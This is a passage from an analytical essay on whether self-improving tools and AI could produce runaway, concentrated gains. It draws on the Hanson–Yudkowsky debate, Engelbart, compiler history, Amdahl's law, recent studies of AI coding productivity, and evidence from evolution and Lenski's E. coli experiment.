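Yudkowsky adds that Engelbart pictured users as clever as himself, and that no software could turn the average person into another Engelbart. He cites the shutdown menu in Microsoft's Windows Vista, which 43 people had a say in for more than a year, with a very unimpressive result. This example is also a problem for Hanson, because a large community of toolmakers improves a tool only if someone can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

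Engelbart would have rejected Yudkowsky's diagnosis. He wrote that a person's intellectual effectiveness was unlikely to be "intelligence limited". His report lists unconscious processing among the things a mind does, so he hadn't forgotten the hidden part of thought, but he bet that most of the room for improvement lay outside the brain. The bet had some merit, since an ordinary schoolchild with a pencil and written numerals can do multiplications that few people could do in their heads. But although written numerals are useful to inventors, they did not by themselves lead to a rapid series of better and better numerals.

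The two men also disagreed about the size of the gain. Yudkowsky had put the benefit of tools like Engelbart's at 10 per cent, which he considered generous. Hanson asked whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only 10 per cent more productive than one in 1950 with no computer, "Even at the task of creating better computer tools?" Yudkowsky answered that office work was irrelevant, because only gains that go into making still better tools can compound, and he doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse. He was right about which gains to count, but 10 per cent looks much too low for people who build software, because a programmer who no longer has to feed in paper tape after every crash can spend that time on the next version.

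### One gain or a chain of them

A large gain can still be a one-time gain, and the rest of the exchange was mainly about this point. Hanson pointed out that many innovations let people change things that nobody could usefully change before, which opens up further growth. He asked why only changes to the design of a mind should count as "recursive".

Yudkowsky answered in a post called "Recursive Self-Improvement" by separating the problems a mind works on from the machinery it works with. An advanced AI that writes a chess program is unchanged afterwards, but if it designs a better way to store and retrieve memories, it can install the result in itself and improve all its later work, including its next attempt to improve its memory. The engineers at SRI could not upgrade their own brains this way. Yudkowsky expected such a system either to stall almost at once or to improve very quickly,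 because steady progress would need just the right rate of diminishing returns. He based part of his case on how brains evolved. Hanson replied that almost any new thing can look familiar or unprecedented, depending on which features one compares.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky tried again with a story about money. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays him $500 a year, spends the $500, and believes that he has discovered compound interest. His income has risen to $100,500 and will stay there. Suppose instead that he puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest. His holding then grows by 4 per cent a year:

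y = $100,000 × 1.04^t

where y is the holding and t is the number of years. After fifty years he has about $711,000. To tell the two cases apart, Yudkowsky suggests dropping an extra $10,000 into the man's lap. If he is in the habit of reinvesting, his income keeps rising as a result. If he isn't, the money makes no lasting difference.

Yudkowsky applied the same test to the chip maker Intel, whose products were then doubling in power about every eighteen months. He guessed that the next doubling might take nineteen months if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, and seventeen if they had computers from ten years in the future. He admitted that he didn't work at Intel, and one reader told him that nobody could design a modern chip on such old machines.

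He then imagined that the engineers themselves were programs running on the chips they designed. The first doubling takes eighteen months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months, the third four and a half, and however many doublings follow, the total never reaches thirty-six months. In symbols, let y be the working time that the engineers experience and t be calendar time. Chip speed grows exponentially with research, and working time passes at the speed of the chips, so, in suitable units,

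dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

and y becomes infinite at a finite date, C. Physical limits would stop this well before infinity, and Yudkowsky called the whole scenario unrealistic. But it passes his test easily. Give these engineers chips that are six doublings ahead and they work 64 times faster, so that a problem that holds them up for ten years of their own time costs the outside world about eight weeks.

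Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was using "recursive" in two senses. If it means that growth accelerates, nobody yet knows which AI systems would be recursive. It could also mean a loop of factors that encourage one another, but plenty of such loops exist without any acceleration. He also complained that the equations left out the usual ingredients of even the simplest growth models, and he asked how Engelbart could have had too little recursion if a process either has it or lacks it. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart had the loop but it was weak, because his inventions did not speed up his engineering enough to produce the next inventions.

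That reply is a partial concession. If the strength of the loop is what counts, then changing the brain isn't essential, and sufficiently good tools could in principle make the loop strong enough, as in the machine shop where each tool passes on 110 per cent. The unchanged brain is a plausible explanation for why loops between people and their tools have been weak so far, but neither man had measured how much faster Engelbart's team built each version of its system than the one before.

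### What one failure can show

Engelbart's failure is only weak evidence against long shots. Suppose an investor in 1963 was evenly split between thinking that projects like his never take over the world and thinking that one in ten does. After watching him fail, she should lower her confidence in the optimistic view from 50 per cent to about 47. If the optimistic view had been that nine in ten succeed, she should lower it to about 9 per cent. UberTool's investors need to believe only that it has a tiny chance, and one failure should barely change that belief. Hanson could not recall any small team that had suddenly gained great power through tools that improved one another. That is stronger evidence, though very few teams have tried.

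Engelbart also differed from UberTool in ways that might explain the outcome. He never tried to take over anything, he showed his best work to a thousand potential rivals, and his team served outside clients. Engelbart himself put much of the blame on differing expectations among his staff, managers, sponsors and clients, and on trying to sell people something they weren't ready for.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both have theories on which Engelbart fails, so his failure doesn't favor either theory. Their views are also closer than they sound. Yudkowsky accepts that progress in computing depended on "thousands and millions of engineers" whom no firm could replace with an internal computer. He thinks this would change if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of their work. He allows that Hanson's thousands of small insights may be necessary, but expects an AI to supply them.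 AI systems that write code have begun to do some of the thinking as well as the typing. METR's estimate that they account for most of Anthropic's recent speed-up suggests a stronger feedback loop than Engelbart's, but doesn't show that each round of gains makes the next one larger. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether such a loop could continue with a fixed stock of chips.

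### The UberTool that everyone owns

One could object that Engelbart's plan worked, but not for Engelbart. Engineers design computers on computers, programmers exchange code over networks, and much of their work improves computers and networks. Yudkowsky grants part of this. Computer mice spread worldwide, he says, but in a broad, slow process that merged into ordinary economic growth. If so, computing is a self-reinforcing skill that no organisation managed to concentrate. Its effect has also been weaker than the objection suggests, at least up to 2008, since Hanson did not count it among the three developments that changed the growth rate of the world economy.

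No single firm won this way, mainly because each depended on all the others. Yudkowsky considers a firm that creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses. If it makes its own researchers 50 per cent more productive, its overall progress speeds up by half of 1 per cent, which the delays of any large organisation could easily cancel out. Further improvements that build on the first don't help much either. Successive gains of 50, 10 and 1 per cent multiply productivity by about 1.67, and the firm may be competing with a world that has a thousand times as many engineers.

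Even a lasting advantage takes a long time to add up. Yudkowsky mentions the investor Warren Buffett, who outperformed the economy for decades and still owned only a small part of it. A firm that starts with a millionth of the rest of the world's output, and grows 10 per cent a year relative to it, needs about 145 years to match it. To catch up in twenty years, the firm would have to double its relative size every year.

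UberTool hopes to protect its lead through secrecy, which Hanson lists among the conditions that help a single competitor pull ahead. Secrecy would have hurt Engelbart's work, because he recruited Irby through a public demonstration and needed to show sponsors what they were paying for. He also couldn't have kept his ideas secret for long, because the people who understood them could leave. Irby later worked on office computers at Xerox.

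Secrecy would also cut a firm off from the users who supply many of the small insights Hanson describes. This matters least when the toolmakers are also the users, as they often are in AI research, where the people who write a faster training program are the first to use it. But UberTool plans to eventually dominate most other industries, and its toolmakers can't learn from one another what a hospital or a coal plant needs.

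## What does the history of software engineering suggest?

Programmers have been making tools for other programmers since the early 1950s, and some have spent their whole careers on it. If skill at making tools could keep increasing itself without limit, people would have had the best chance to notice it in software.

### The toolmakers and their customers

A compiler is a program that translates code people can read into instructions a chip can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language that it translates, so they can use it on itself. Suppose they find a way to make every translated program run 10 per cent faster. When the new compiler translates its own code, it also becomes 10 per cent faster. Repeating the step changes nothing, because it produces exactly the same program. The makers of GCC, a free compiler first released in 1987, check for errors by confirming that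 the last two copies are identical. The next gain has to come from a person with a new idea, and such ideas come slowly. Todd Proebsting, a compiler researcher, estimated in 1998 that work on compilers doubled the speed of programs about every 18 years.

Other specialists make development environments, the programs in which programmers write, run and correct code. A third group makes chip design software, which turns an engineer's description of what a circuit should do into a layout of transistors and wires.

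None of these groups went on to dominate the industries that used its tools. They mostly sold the tools or gave them away. Anyone could download GCC, and in 1983 Borland sold Turbo Pascal, a compiler and editor, for $49.95. Synopsys and Cadence license chip design software to companies that compete with one another. Some large firms kept tools to themselves. Google did so with the system it uses to assemble its programs, but released most of it in 2015.

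They had a good commercial reason to sell. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that because software costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy, using n copies of a program multiplies its developers' productivity by n. If a tool saves a programmer a tenth of her time, a firm that keeps it for its own 50 programmers saves the work of five people. If the firm sells it to 10,000 programmers elsewhere, it saves the work of a thousand and can charge for part of that. Tomasik reports a similar argument by the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who thought that a self-improving AI would do better to specialise and sell its services than to try to outpace the whole world economy alone.

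### Brooks's two kinds of difficulty

Brooks predicted that no single development in technology or management would make programmers ten times more productive within a decade. He divided the difficulties of programming into "essence", which belongs to the problem, and "accident", which comes from the tools of the day. For someone writing a payroll program in 1955, remembering which memory location held the tax rate was an accidental difficulty. Working out what to pay an employee who changes jobs mid-month and then takes unpaid leave was an essential difficulty, and it is no easier today.

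He thought the essential part would stay hard for several reasons. No two parts of a large program are alike, so complexity grows faster than size. Programs have to fit rules that institutions made for their own reasons, and users of a successful program keep asking for changes. Nobody can draw a whole program in a single picture, the way an architect can draw a floor plan.

The great advances up to 1986 had all removed accidental difficulties, and each stopped helping when there was little left to remove. High-level languages, which spare the programmer from thinking about memory locations, had raised productivity at least fivefold by most estimates. Computers that responded at once, instead of returning results hours later, helped programmers keep their train of thought. But people can't notice a delay of less than about 100 milliseconds, so responding faster than that didn't help.

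Brooks concluded that removing all the remaining accidental work would bring a tenfold gain only if that work took up more than nine-tenths of all effort. He believed it took up much less, though he offered no measurements. He also expected little from AI, because he thought the hard thing about software was "deciding what to say, not saying it". This was a fair judgement of the AI of 1986, which mostly applied rules that human experts had written down. It is less convincing for a system that can draft, test and revise a design, because such a system is also doing essential work.

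### Why a faster part does little for the whole

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, had made a similar argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a share p of a job becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a programmer spends 40 per cent of her time coding, and coding becomes ten times faster. In a 40-hour week, her 16 hours of coding shrink to 1.6, but the 24 hours she spends on meetings, design and checking remain. A week's work now takes 25.6 hours, so she works about 1.56 times faster overall.

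A second tenfold improvement in coding would bring her overall speedup to only 1.66, because coding now takes up about 6 per cent of her time. Even instant coding would bring it to only 1.67. A loop of self-improving tools can stall in this way if each round speeds up a part of the work that the previous round has already made small.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, they do more of whatever has become easier, which makes gains hard to measure. In a survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, because this can differ from how much time they saved. In one of its examples, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. This might save her three days over building it by hand, but if she would never have built it by hand, the dashboard may be worth much less than three days of her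 time. In a separate analysis of seven of its own technical staff, METR (2026) estimated that AI made the tasks they used it for 1.5 to 13 times faster, but the analyst thought their overall productivity had risen by substantially less.

### Intel's loop

Chip makers have an unusually direct feedback loop. In a passage that Vinding quotes, the software engineer Ramez Naam described how it worked at Intel in 2010. Intel's engineers designed chips on computers that contained Intel's chips. Faster chips let them run more detailed simulations and automate more of the design work, which helped them design the next chip. But Intel's growth slowed as it got bigger, and the company did not pull far ahead of the rest of the economy. Naam concluded that positive feedback loops usually meet negative ones that slow them down.

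A company's growth is a poor measure of its skill, because growth can slow once most customers have bought a chip, even if the company keeps getting better at designing them. Chips improved at a steady rate for decades, but Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), found that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The loop was real, but Intel and its rivals also had to keep hiring more researchers to sustain the pace.

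Hanson attributes this to engineers' tasks growing harder as their aids improved. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and engineers could draw its layout by hand. Large modern chips have tens of billions. If software lets an engineer place each transistor a thousand times faster, but the new chip has a million times as many, the layout still takes a thousand times as much work as before.

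Intel didn't have the loop to itself, either. It sold its fastest chips to anyone who wanted them, including engineers at other chip companies.

### Trials of AI help for programmers

Many programmers have used AI systems that write code since 2022, so these arguments can now be tested with data. METR ran one of the few randomised trials in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. According to *IACDM* (2026), the developers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it.

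The result is less precise than it sounds. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis, reproduces the 19 per cent figure but also finds that AI increased the developers' total hours by 24 per cent. The two figures differ because the methods give different weight to long tasks. With a stricter method for small samples, the range of plausible values just includes zero. The trial is better evidence that programmers misjudge how much AI helps them than that AI slowed them down.

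METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks with AI took the returning developers 18 per cent less time and the new ones 4 per cent less, but the uncertainty range for each figure included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable because between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI. METR thinks the true gain was larger, since the missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most.

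A later pilot avoids this problem by letting everyone use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, or further training an already trained model. They were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. The Fable group took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus group did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two models, it doesn't estimate how much either helps compared with no AI. But the task is a small piece of real AI improvement, and people did it much faster with the newer model.

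### What happens to the extra code

Larger studies follow programmers in their normal jobs, without random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had announced that AI should double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check and merge into the product. Before the announcement, each active developer submitted about 21 a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44, and the share that colleagues accepted had fallen only from 91 to 85 per cent.

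Other things changed at the company during that time, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. Output rose by about 12 per cent at first, and the rest of the gain built up as people used the tools more. Some other statistical methods gave smaller effects. The company was also close to an ideal case, with no limit on what developers could spend on AI.

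The extra output moved the bottleneck from writing code to checking it. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. Humans reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and AI systems reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, although that measure would miss faults that take a long time to appear. AI also raised output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. This may help explain METR's first result, because the developers in that study worked on mature projects.

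The bottleneck is even clearer in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It matched people who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier to estimate the combined effect of three generations of tools: those that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

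| Output | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases to users | 1.3 |

Some of the 17-fold increase in lines of code is probably padding, since AI systems can be wordy. But commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by only 30, which fits the idea that people still have to do the later stages themselves. The researchers summarise this with an elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero if the two are useless except in fixed proportions, and they estimate it at 0.25 for AI output and human effort. In a simple version of such a model, where code and effort both start at 1 and count equally,

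output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 per cent.

Even the additional releases may not have helped users much. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen in most of the four app stores they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of what an AI developer's engineers produce.

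### Tools that choose what to build

AI research has its own slow stages. Faster coding does not shorten a three-month training run or supply the chips for it. Vinding argues that if a million times as many agents were writing software, hardware production and energy would soon limit progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet the models' benchmark scores were rising only about twice as fast as before. The staff may have overestimated their gains, as the developers in METR's first trial did, or slower stages of research may have limited much of the benefit. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks serious enough to prevent further progress.

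A compiler never chose which program someone should write next, but an AI agent may be able to propose an experiment, run it and use the result to choose another. Brooks thought the hardest single part of building software was deciding precisely what to build, and in AI research that decision is largely a matter of research taste. If agents come to make such decisions well, the share of the work that AI speeds up could rise far above 40 per cent. By Amdahl's formula, making 90 per cent of the work ten times faster makes the whole 5.3 times faster, and raising that share to 99 per cent makes it 9.2 times faster. Such an agent also would not have to stop after one pass, as a compiler does when it translates itself, because it could look for a different improvement each time.

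Deciding what to build may also be easier in some AI research than in ordinary software. Brooks's clients didn't know what they wanted until they had tried a version of it. Someone speeding up a training script knows what she wants and can test within minutes whether she got it. That is less true of teaching contract law to a model, where someone first has to decide what counts as a good answer.

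AI companies also have more reason than compiler makers to keep their best tools to themselves for a while. A company that uses a model in its own research can benefit from it before customers do, and much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from models it had not released. A company can still sell such models later, as toolmakers usually have done.

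## What does evolution suggest?

Evolution has been improving living things for far longer than people have been improving software. People who argue about AI draw three different comparisons with evolution and often fail to distinguish them. First, natural selection has no intelligence, yet it produced intelligent animals. Second, some genes change how fast a population evolves, which raises the question of whether anything in nature specialises in improvement. Third, humans became far more capable than the other apes in a short time by evolutionary standards.

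### A mindless process that made minds

Natural selection needs only organisms that copy themselves with occasional differences that affect how many offspring they leave. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated what follows from this in June 2008. Yudkowsky pointed out that a cat is far more complicated than the process of mutation, genetic mixing and reproduction that produced it, so a process can be much simpler than the mind it produces.

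A thought experiment by Yudkowsky supports the claim that skill at improving AI is separable from general intelligence. In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he imagines an AI with roughly the general intelligence of *Homo erectus*, an extinct human relative, but much greater programming ability. Blind evolution got from *Homo erectus* to modern humans, so he says we can't easily rule out that such an AI, running fast, could improve itself that far too.

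But evolution paid an enormous price in time and failed trials. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers a fraction *s* more offspring than average, in a population of *N*. Two standard approximations describe what happens to it:

chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2*s*

generations needed if it does ≈ 2 ln(*N*) / *s*

In Yudkowsky's example, *s* is 3 per cent and *N* is 500,000. The mutation has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and needs 875 generations to do so, or about 22,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. On average, it would have to arise about 17 times before it spread. Many unrelated improvements can spread at once, but one that works only in combination with another can't spread until the other is common. In 300,000 generations, there is time for only about 340 improvements of this size one after another.

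Simulating the entire evolution of intelligence on a computer would take far more computing power than anyone has. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* cites an estimate by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that reaching the necessary computing power would take more than a century of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. At one doubling every two years, a century multiplies computing power by about a million billion.

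Engineers can take shortcuts, though. Evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, because half a wheel is rarely useful to an animal. But an engineer can imagine the whole wheel before building it. Yudkowsky therefore treats a problem's difficulty for natural selection as an upper limit on its difficulty for engineers.

The evolution of intelligence on Earth is weaker evidence than it seems about how hard intelligence was to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* that observers will always find that intelligent life arose on their own planet, however rarely it arises elsewhere. Yudkowsky compares this to a crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, when every lock takes much longer than that on average. The few who succeed will have spent similar amounts of time on each lock, even if one was ten times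 harder than another, so we can learn little from their times about which locks were hard.

The same reasoning suggests that very hard steps should be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history, and so the few million years between early apelike human ancestors and modern humans are too short to contain one. Shulman's slides for MIRI add that octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly intelligent, although their last common ancestor resembled a flatworm. This may mean that human-level intelligence is easy to reach from such an ancestor, but the last step from crow to human level could still be hard, or that ancestor could have had an unusually promising nervous system.

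Natural selection is also broader than its very simple method suggests. It works on everything from eyes to immune systems, and the environment supplies the tests. An animal has to find food, avoid predators and survive disease, so a brain that handles only one of these problems usually fails. Someone using a narrow AI system to build a general one, or simulating evolution on a computer, would have to supply similarly broad tests. Evolution shows that a process can improve minds without having general intelligence itself, provided it gets enough trials and good enough tests.

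### Has anything evolved to speed up evolution?

Evolvability is a population's capacity to produce inherited differences that selection can use. Sex can increase it. When two bacteria in a population that reproduces by cloning each acquire a different helpful mutation, their descendants compete, and one of the mutations usually disappears. If the two bacteria could mix their genes, some of their offspring would have both mutations.

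A population can also mutate more often. Cells check and repair their DNA as they copy it, and a mutation that breaks part of the repair machinery lets more errors through. In bacteria, such defects can make mutations 50 to 100 times as common, according to *Adapting the engine to the fuel*. This is risky because harmful mutations become more common along with helpful ones.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988. He started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestral strain, and each day a researcher moves a small sample of each population into a fresh flask with a little glucose. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports that the experiment has run for more than 73,000 generations. The bacteria reproduce asexually. Six of the 12 populations lost part of their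 DNA repair and began to mutate much faster.

Researchers measure fitness by growing the evolved bacteria in competition with their ancestor. After 50,000 generations, the evolved bacteria grew roughly 70 per cent faster than the ancestor on average. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) found that the gains kept slowing but showed no sign of reaching a ceiling. The populations differed only slightly in fitness, and differences in mutation rate explained only some of that variation.

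Shorter experiments also found modest effects. In *Inactivation of a Mismatch-Repair System Diversifies Genotypic Landscape of Escherichia coli*, researchers disabled a DNA repair gene and let the bacteria evolve for 800 generations. These bacteria improved faster at first, but the final difference was within the margin of error. They grew 2.45 times as fast as their ancestor, compared with 2.29 times for bacteria with working repair.

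*High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* compared four strains with different mutation rates over 3,000 generations. Fitness here is a strain's maximum growth rate minus a comparison strain's, and the last column is the starting value plus the gain.

| Mutation rate | Fitness at start | Gain | Fitness at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.34 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Second lowest | 0.32 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
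| Second highest | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Highest | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Each gain is uncertain by about 0.2, and the strain that gained most had started furthest behind. But the strain with the highest mutation rate gained least, which suggests that beyond some point extra mutations do more harm than good.

The benefit is probably small because a large population already has plenty of helpful mutations. Lenski's flasks never hold fewer than a few million bacteria, so several improved lineages often compete at once, and most of them lose. Producing mutations a hundred times faster does little to shorten that competition. Amdahl's law describes the same problem in programming, where writing code faster doesn't reduce the time spent in meetings.

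A high mutation rate also weakens bacteria's ability to grow outside the environment they evolved in. The bacteria had only glucose to live on, yet *The Origins of Specialization* reports that over the first 2,000 generations, selection for this one narrow task improved their fitness in other environments more often than it reduced it. When Leiby and Marx tested the populations after 50,000 generations, in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation* (2014), the fast-mutating ones had lost more of their ability to grow on other foods, because mutations had damaged abilities they no longer needed.

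Natural selection has no foresight, so it favours such traits only indirectly. A broken repair gene does not itself help a bacterium grow, but it spreads when it happens to cause a helpful mutation in the same cell, because the cell's descendants inherit both. Once helpful mutations become scarce, the harmful ones matter more. *Mutation Rate Dynamics in a Bacterial Population Reflect Tension Between Adaptation and Genetic Load* (Wielgoss et al., 2013) describes this in one of Lenski's populations. Its mutation rate rose about 150-fold, and then two new lineages with about half that rate spread.

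Yudkowsky says that any trait that speeds up evolution will die out unless it also helps within the next generation or two. The benefits of sex to later generations therefore cannot explain how it first arose. Biologists still debate whether selection ever adjusts mutation rates *because* the new rate helps a population adapt.

Some genes speed up evolution, but no known species survives by specialising in this. That is weak evidence that a company couldn't succeed by specialising in improvement, because a company has foresight. It can pay a team for ten years before seeing any benefit, and it can stop work on a method that works now but has no long-term promise. Yudkowsky concedes that human societies also spend too little on better methods of improvement, since the benefits are slow, uncertain and hard to keep from others. An AI company has less of this problem if it can use a better training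 method itself within months.

These cases are mostly relevant to whether each improvement can make the next one easier. Evolution has produced changes that altered how evolution works, but a broken DNA repair gene changes the speed of evolution once and doesn't make the next such change easier to find.

### Yudkowsky's two levels and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky thinks this kind of feedback has been rare throughout history. He calls the things that a process improves the "object level" and the process itself the "meta level", a distinction he later used against Engelbart. In biology, wings and teeth are at the object level, while selection and sexual mixing are at the meta level. In human history, inventions are at the object level, and the brain does most of the inventing.

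Progress can speed up even if the meta level never changes, because one discovery makes others possible. A metalworker who learns to make good steel can make better drills and use them to make engines. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) calls this kind of building on earlier success "recursive improvement" in both biology and technology. Yudkowsky would put most of it at the object level, since the metalworker has the same kind of brain after inventing the engine as before. Writing and science improved how people think, but in his view their effect on the brain is shallow. An AI that could redesign all of its own thinking would not have a fixed part like the human brain.

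Hanson replied the same day in a post called "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism". He took Yudkowsky to be ranking the causes of growth, with new kinds of improver at the top, then changes to an existing improver, such as sex or science, then ordinary inventions. On that ranking, the arrival of human culture should have increased growth far more than farming or industry did, but Hanson estimated that the three jumps were similar in size. He also doubted that writing caused farming, because few early farmers could write and what people wrote didn't help with crops. He guessed that industry took off when the economy became large and dense enough to support networks of specialists, since scientific thinking had appeared many times before without much effect.

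Yudkowsky said that Hanson had read too much into his account. He wanted to measure how fast good designs appear, which can be quite different from how fast a population grows. For example, a new kind of wolf might be 20 per cent better at hunting but use 10 per cent more energy, and as it replaced the old kind, the same prey could support fewer wolves. He also thought that farming did affect the meta level in a way, because it supported a hundred times as many people and so a hundred times as many brains. He said that since deeper changes are rare, most of the record should reflect ordinary inventions, some of them huge.

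Hanson then asked why anyone should worry that a future meta-level change would speed things up if such changes had no clear link to past accelerations. Yudkowsky's theory is coherent, but after his clarifications the historical record offers little support for it. The record doesn't refute the theory either, because nobody has yet seen a mind that can redesign itself.

Hanson also objected that being able to change one's own meta level does not mean knowing how to improve it. People can already edit genes, for example, but they don't know which edits would produce a much better brain. Likewise, being able to rewrite its own code would do little for an AI that lacked skill at improving AI.

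### What separated humans from other apes?

Yudkowsky's other evidence is the evolution of the human brain. By his rough dates, *Homo erectus* appeared 3.2 million years after *Australopithecus*, an early apelike ancestor, and modern humans appeared 1.8 million years after that. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, we would expect the second stage to have taken far longer than the first. Human brains also look much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, so fairly small changes in design seem to have made a great difference.

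The brain's energy use supports the same conclusion. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation had let it do the same work with 19 per cent, and additional thinking was of little use, selection would have favoured a smaller brain. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better designs made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, and he suspects that larger brains also made further design improvements more valuable. That would be a feedback loop in which improvements in intelligence increased the value of further ones.

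But the reproductive benefit of greater intelligence may not reflect how much more a mind can do. Yudkowsky concedes that if people compete to mate with whoever seems cleverest, being slightly cleverer can bring a large reproductive advantage. Selection on brains may also have become much stronger, in which case the later gains were faster for that reason.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* counters that natural selection was not selecting for the things humans excel at. It favoured animals that prospered physically and socially in the short term, and by that standard humans may not be disproportionately better than earlier apes. If someone bred sheepdogs for herding for a century and then started breeding them for racing, the dogs' speed might jump, but that wouldn't mean speed suddenly becomes easy to improve once dogs reach a certain level.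 AI developers already select for programming and mathematics, so the human example is little reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

AI Impacts also doubts that individual intelligence explains most of human success. The alternative explanation is that humans are unusually good at learning from one another, so knowledge builds up over generations. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better on social tasks such as copying a solution they had just seen. The human experimenters may have given the children an advantage on the social tasks, and results from toddlers may not hold for adults. Still, the result is hard to explain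 if humans simply have more of one general ability.

If people became so capable mainly through cultural learning, then a fairly specific ability eventually made them better at almost everything else. This gives some support to the idea that an AI could start with a narrow talent and end up with broad abilities, but less to the idea that the talent would stay narrow.

Yudkowsky doubts that sharing knowledge is enough. He thinks chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. But he takes seriously the possibility that sharing knowledge brought only a one-time gain. Going from no accumulated knowledge to a little may matter far more than going from a little to a lot. If so, the step from ape to human would be a poor guide to what comes after it.

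*From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 paper by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, treats genes, culture and cooperation as separate causes of the growth in human abilities. It pairs each with a way AI systems could improve themselves.

| Human process | AI counterpart | What improves |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic evolution | "Genetic" self-improvement | Code, network designs and chips |
| Cultural evolution | "Memetic" self-improvement | Reusable results such as proofs, software tools and training data |
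| Cooperative evolution | "Cooperative" self-improvement | How a group of AI systems divides its work |

Human genes change slowly, so most of the recent gains in what people can do have come from culture and cooperation. An AI system's code can be changed much faster, so the researchers think that genetic improvement, meaning changes to that code, could matter more for AI than it has for humans since our species appeared. Memetic improvement, which comes from learning and culture, can also go far on its own. The program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself, with no change to its basic design.

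To illustrate cooperation, the researchers say that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every earlier physics text available. Cooperation becomes self-reinforcing if the time and resources that specialists save go into supporting more specialists. The researchers are unsure whether this will matter much for AI, because groups of AI agents today benefit mostly from working in parallel and their specialisation is often superficial.

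The mapping separates ways of improving, but it doesn't show that any of them can achieve much without general intelligence. Einstein, for example, needed both the physics texts and the ability to understand them.

Hanson thinks the human lead over chimpanzees, which also looks like a case of concentrated skill, lasted because useful genes could not pass from our ancestors to chimpanzees. Ideas spread among humans by imitation and conversation, so the first farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads. AI companies can also learn from each other, by hiring competitors' staff, reading their papers and studying their products. Yudkowsky replies that AI systems may differ so much in design that an improvement to one is useless to another, which would create something like the barrier between species.

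## Can a narrow system improve AI systems?

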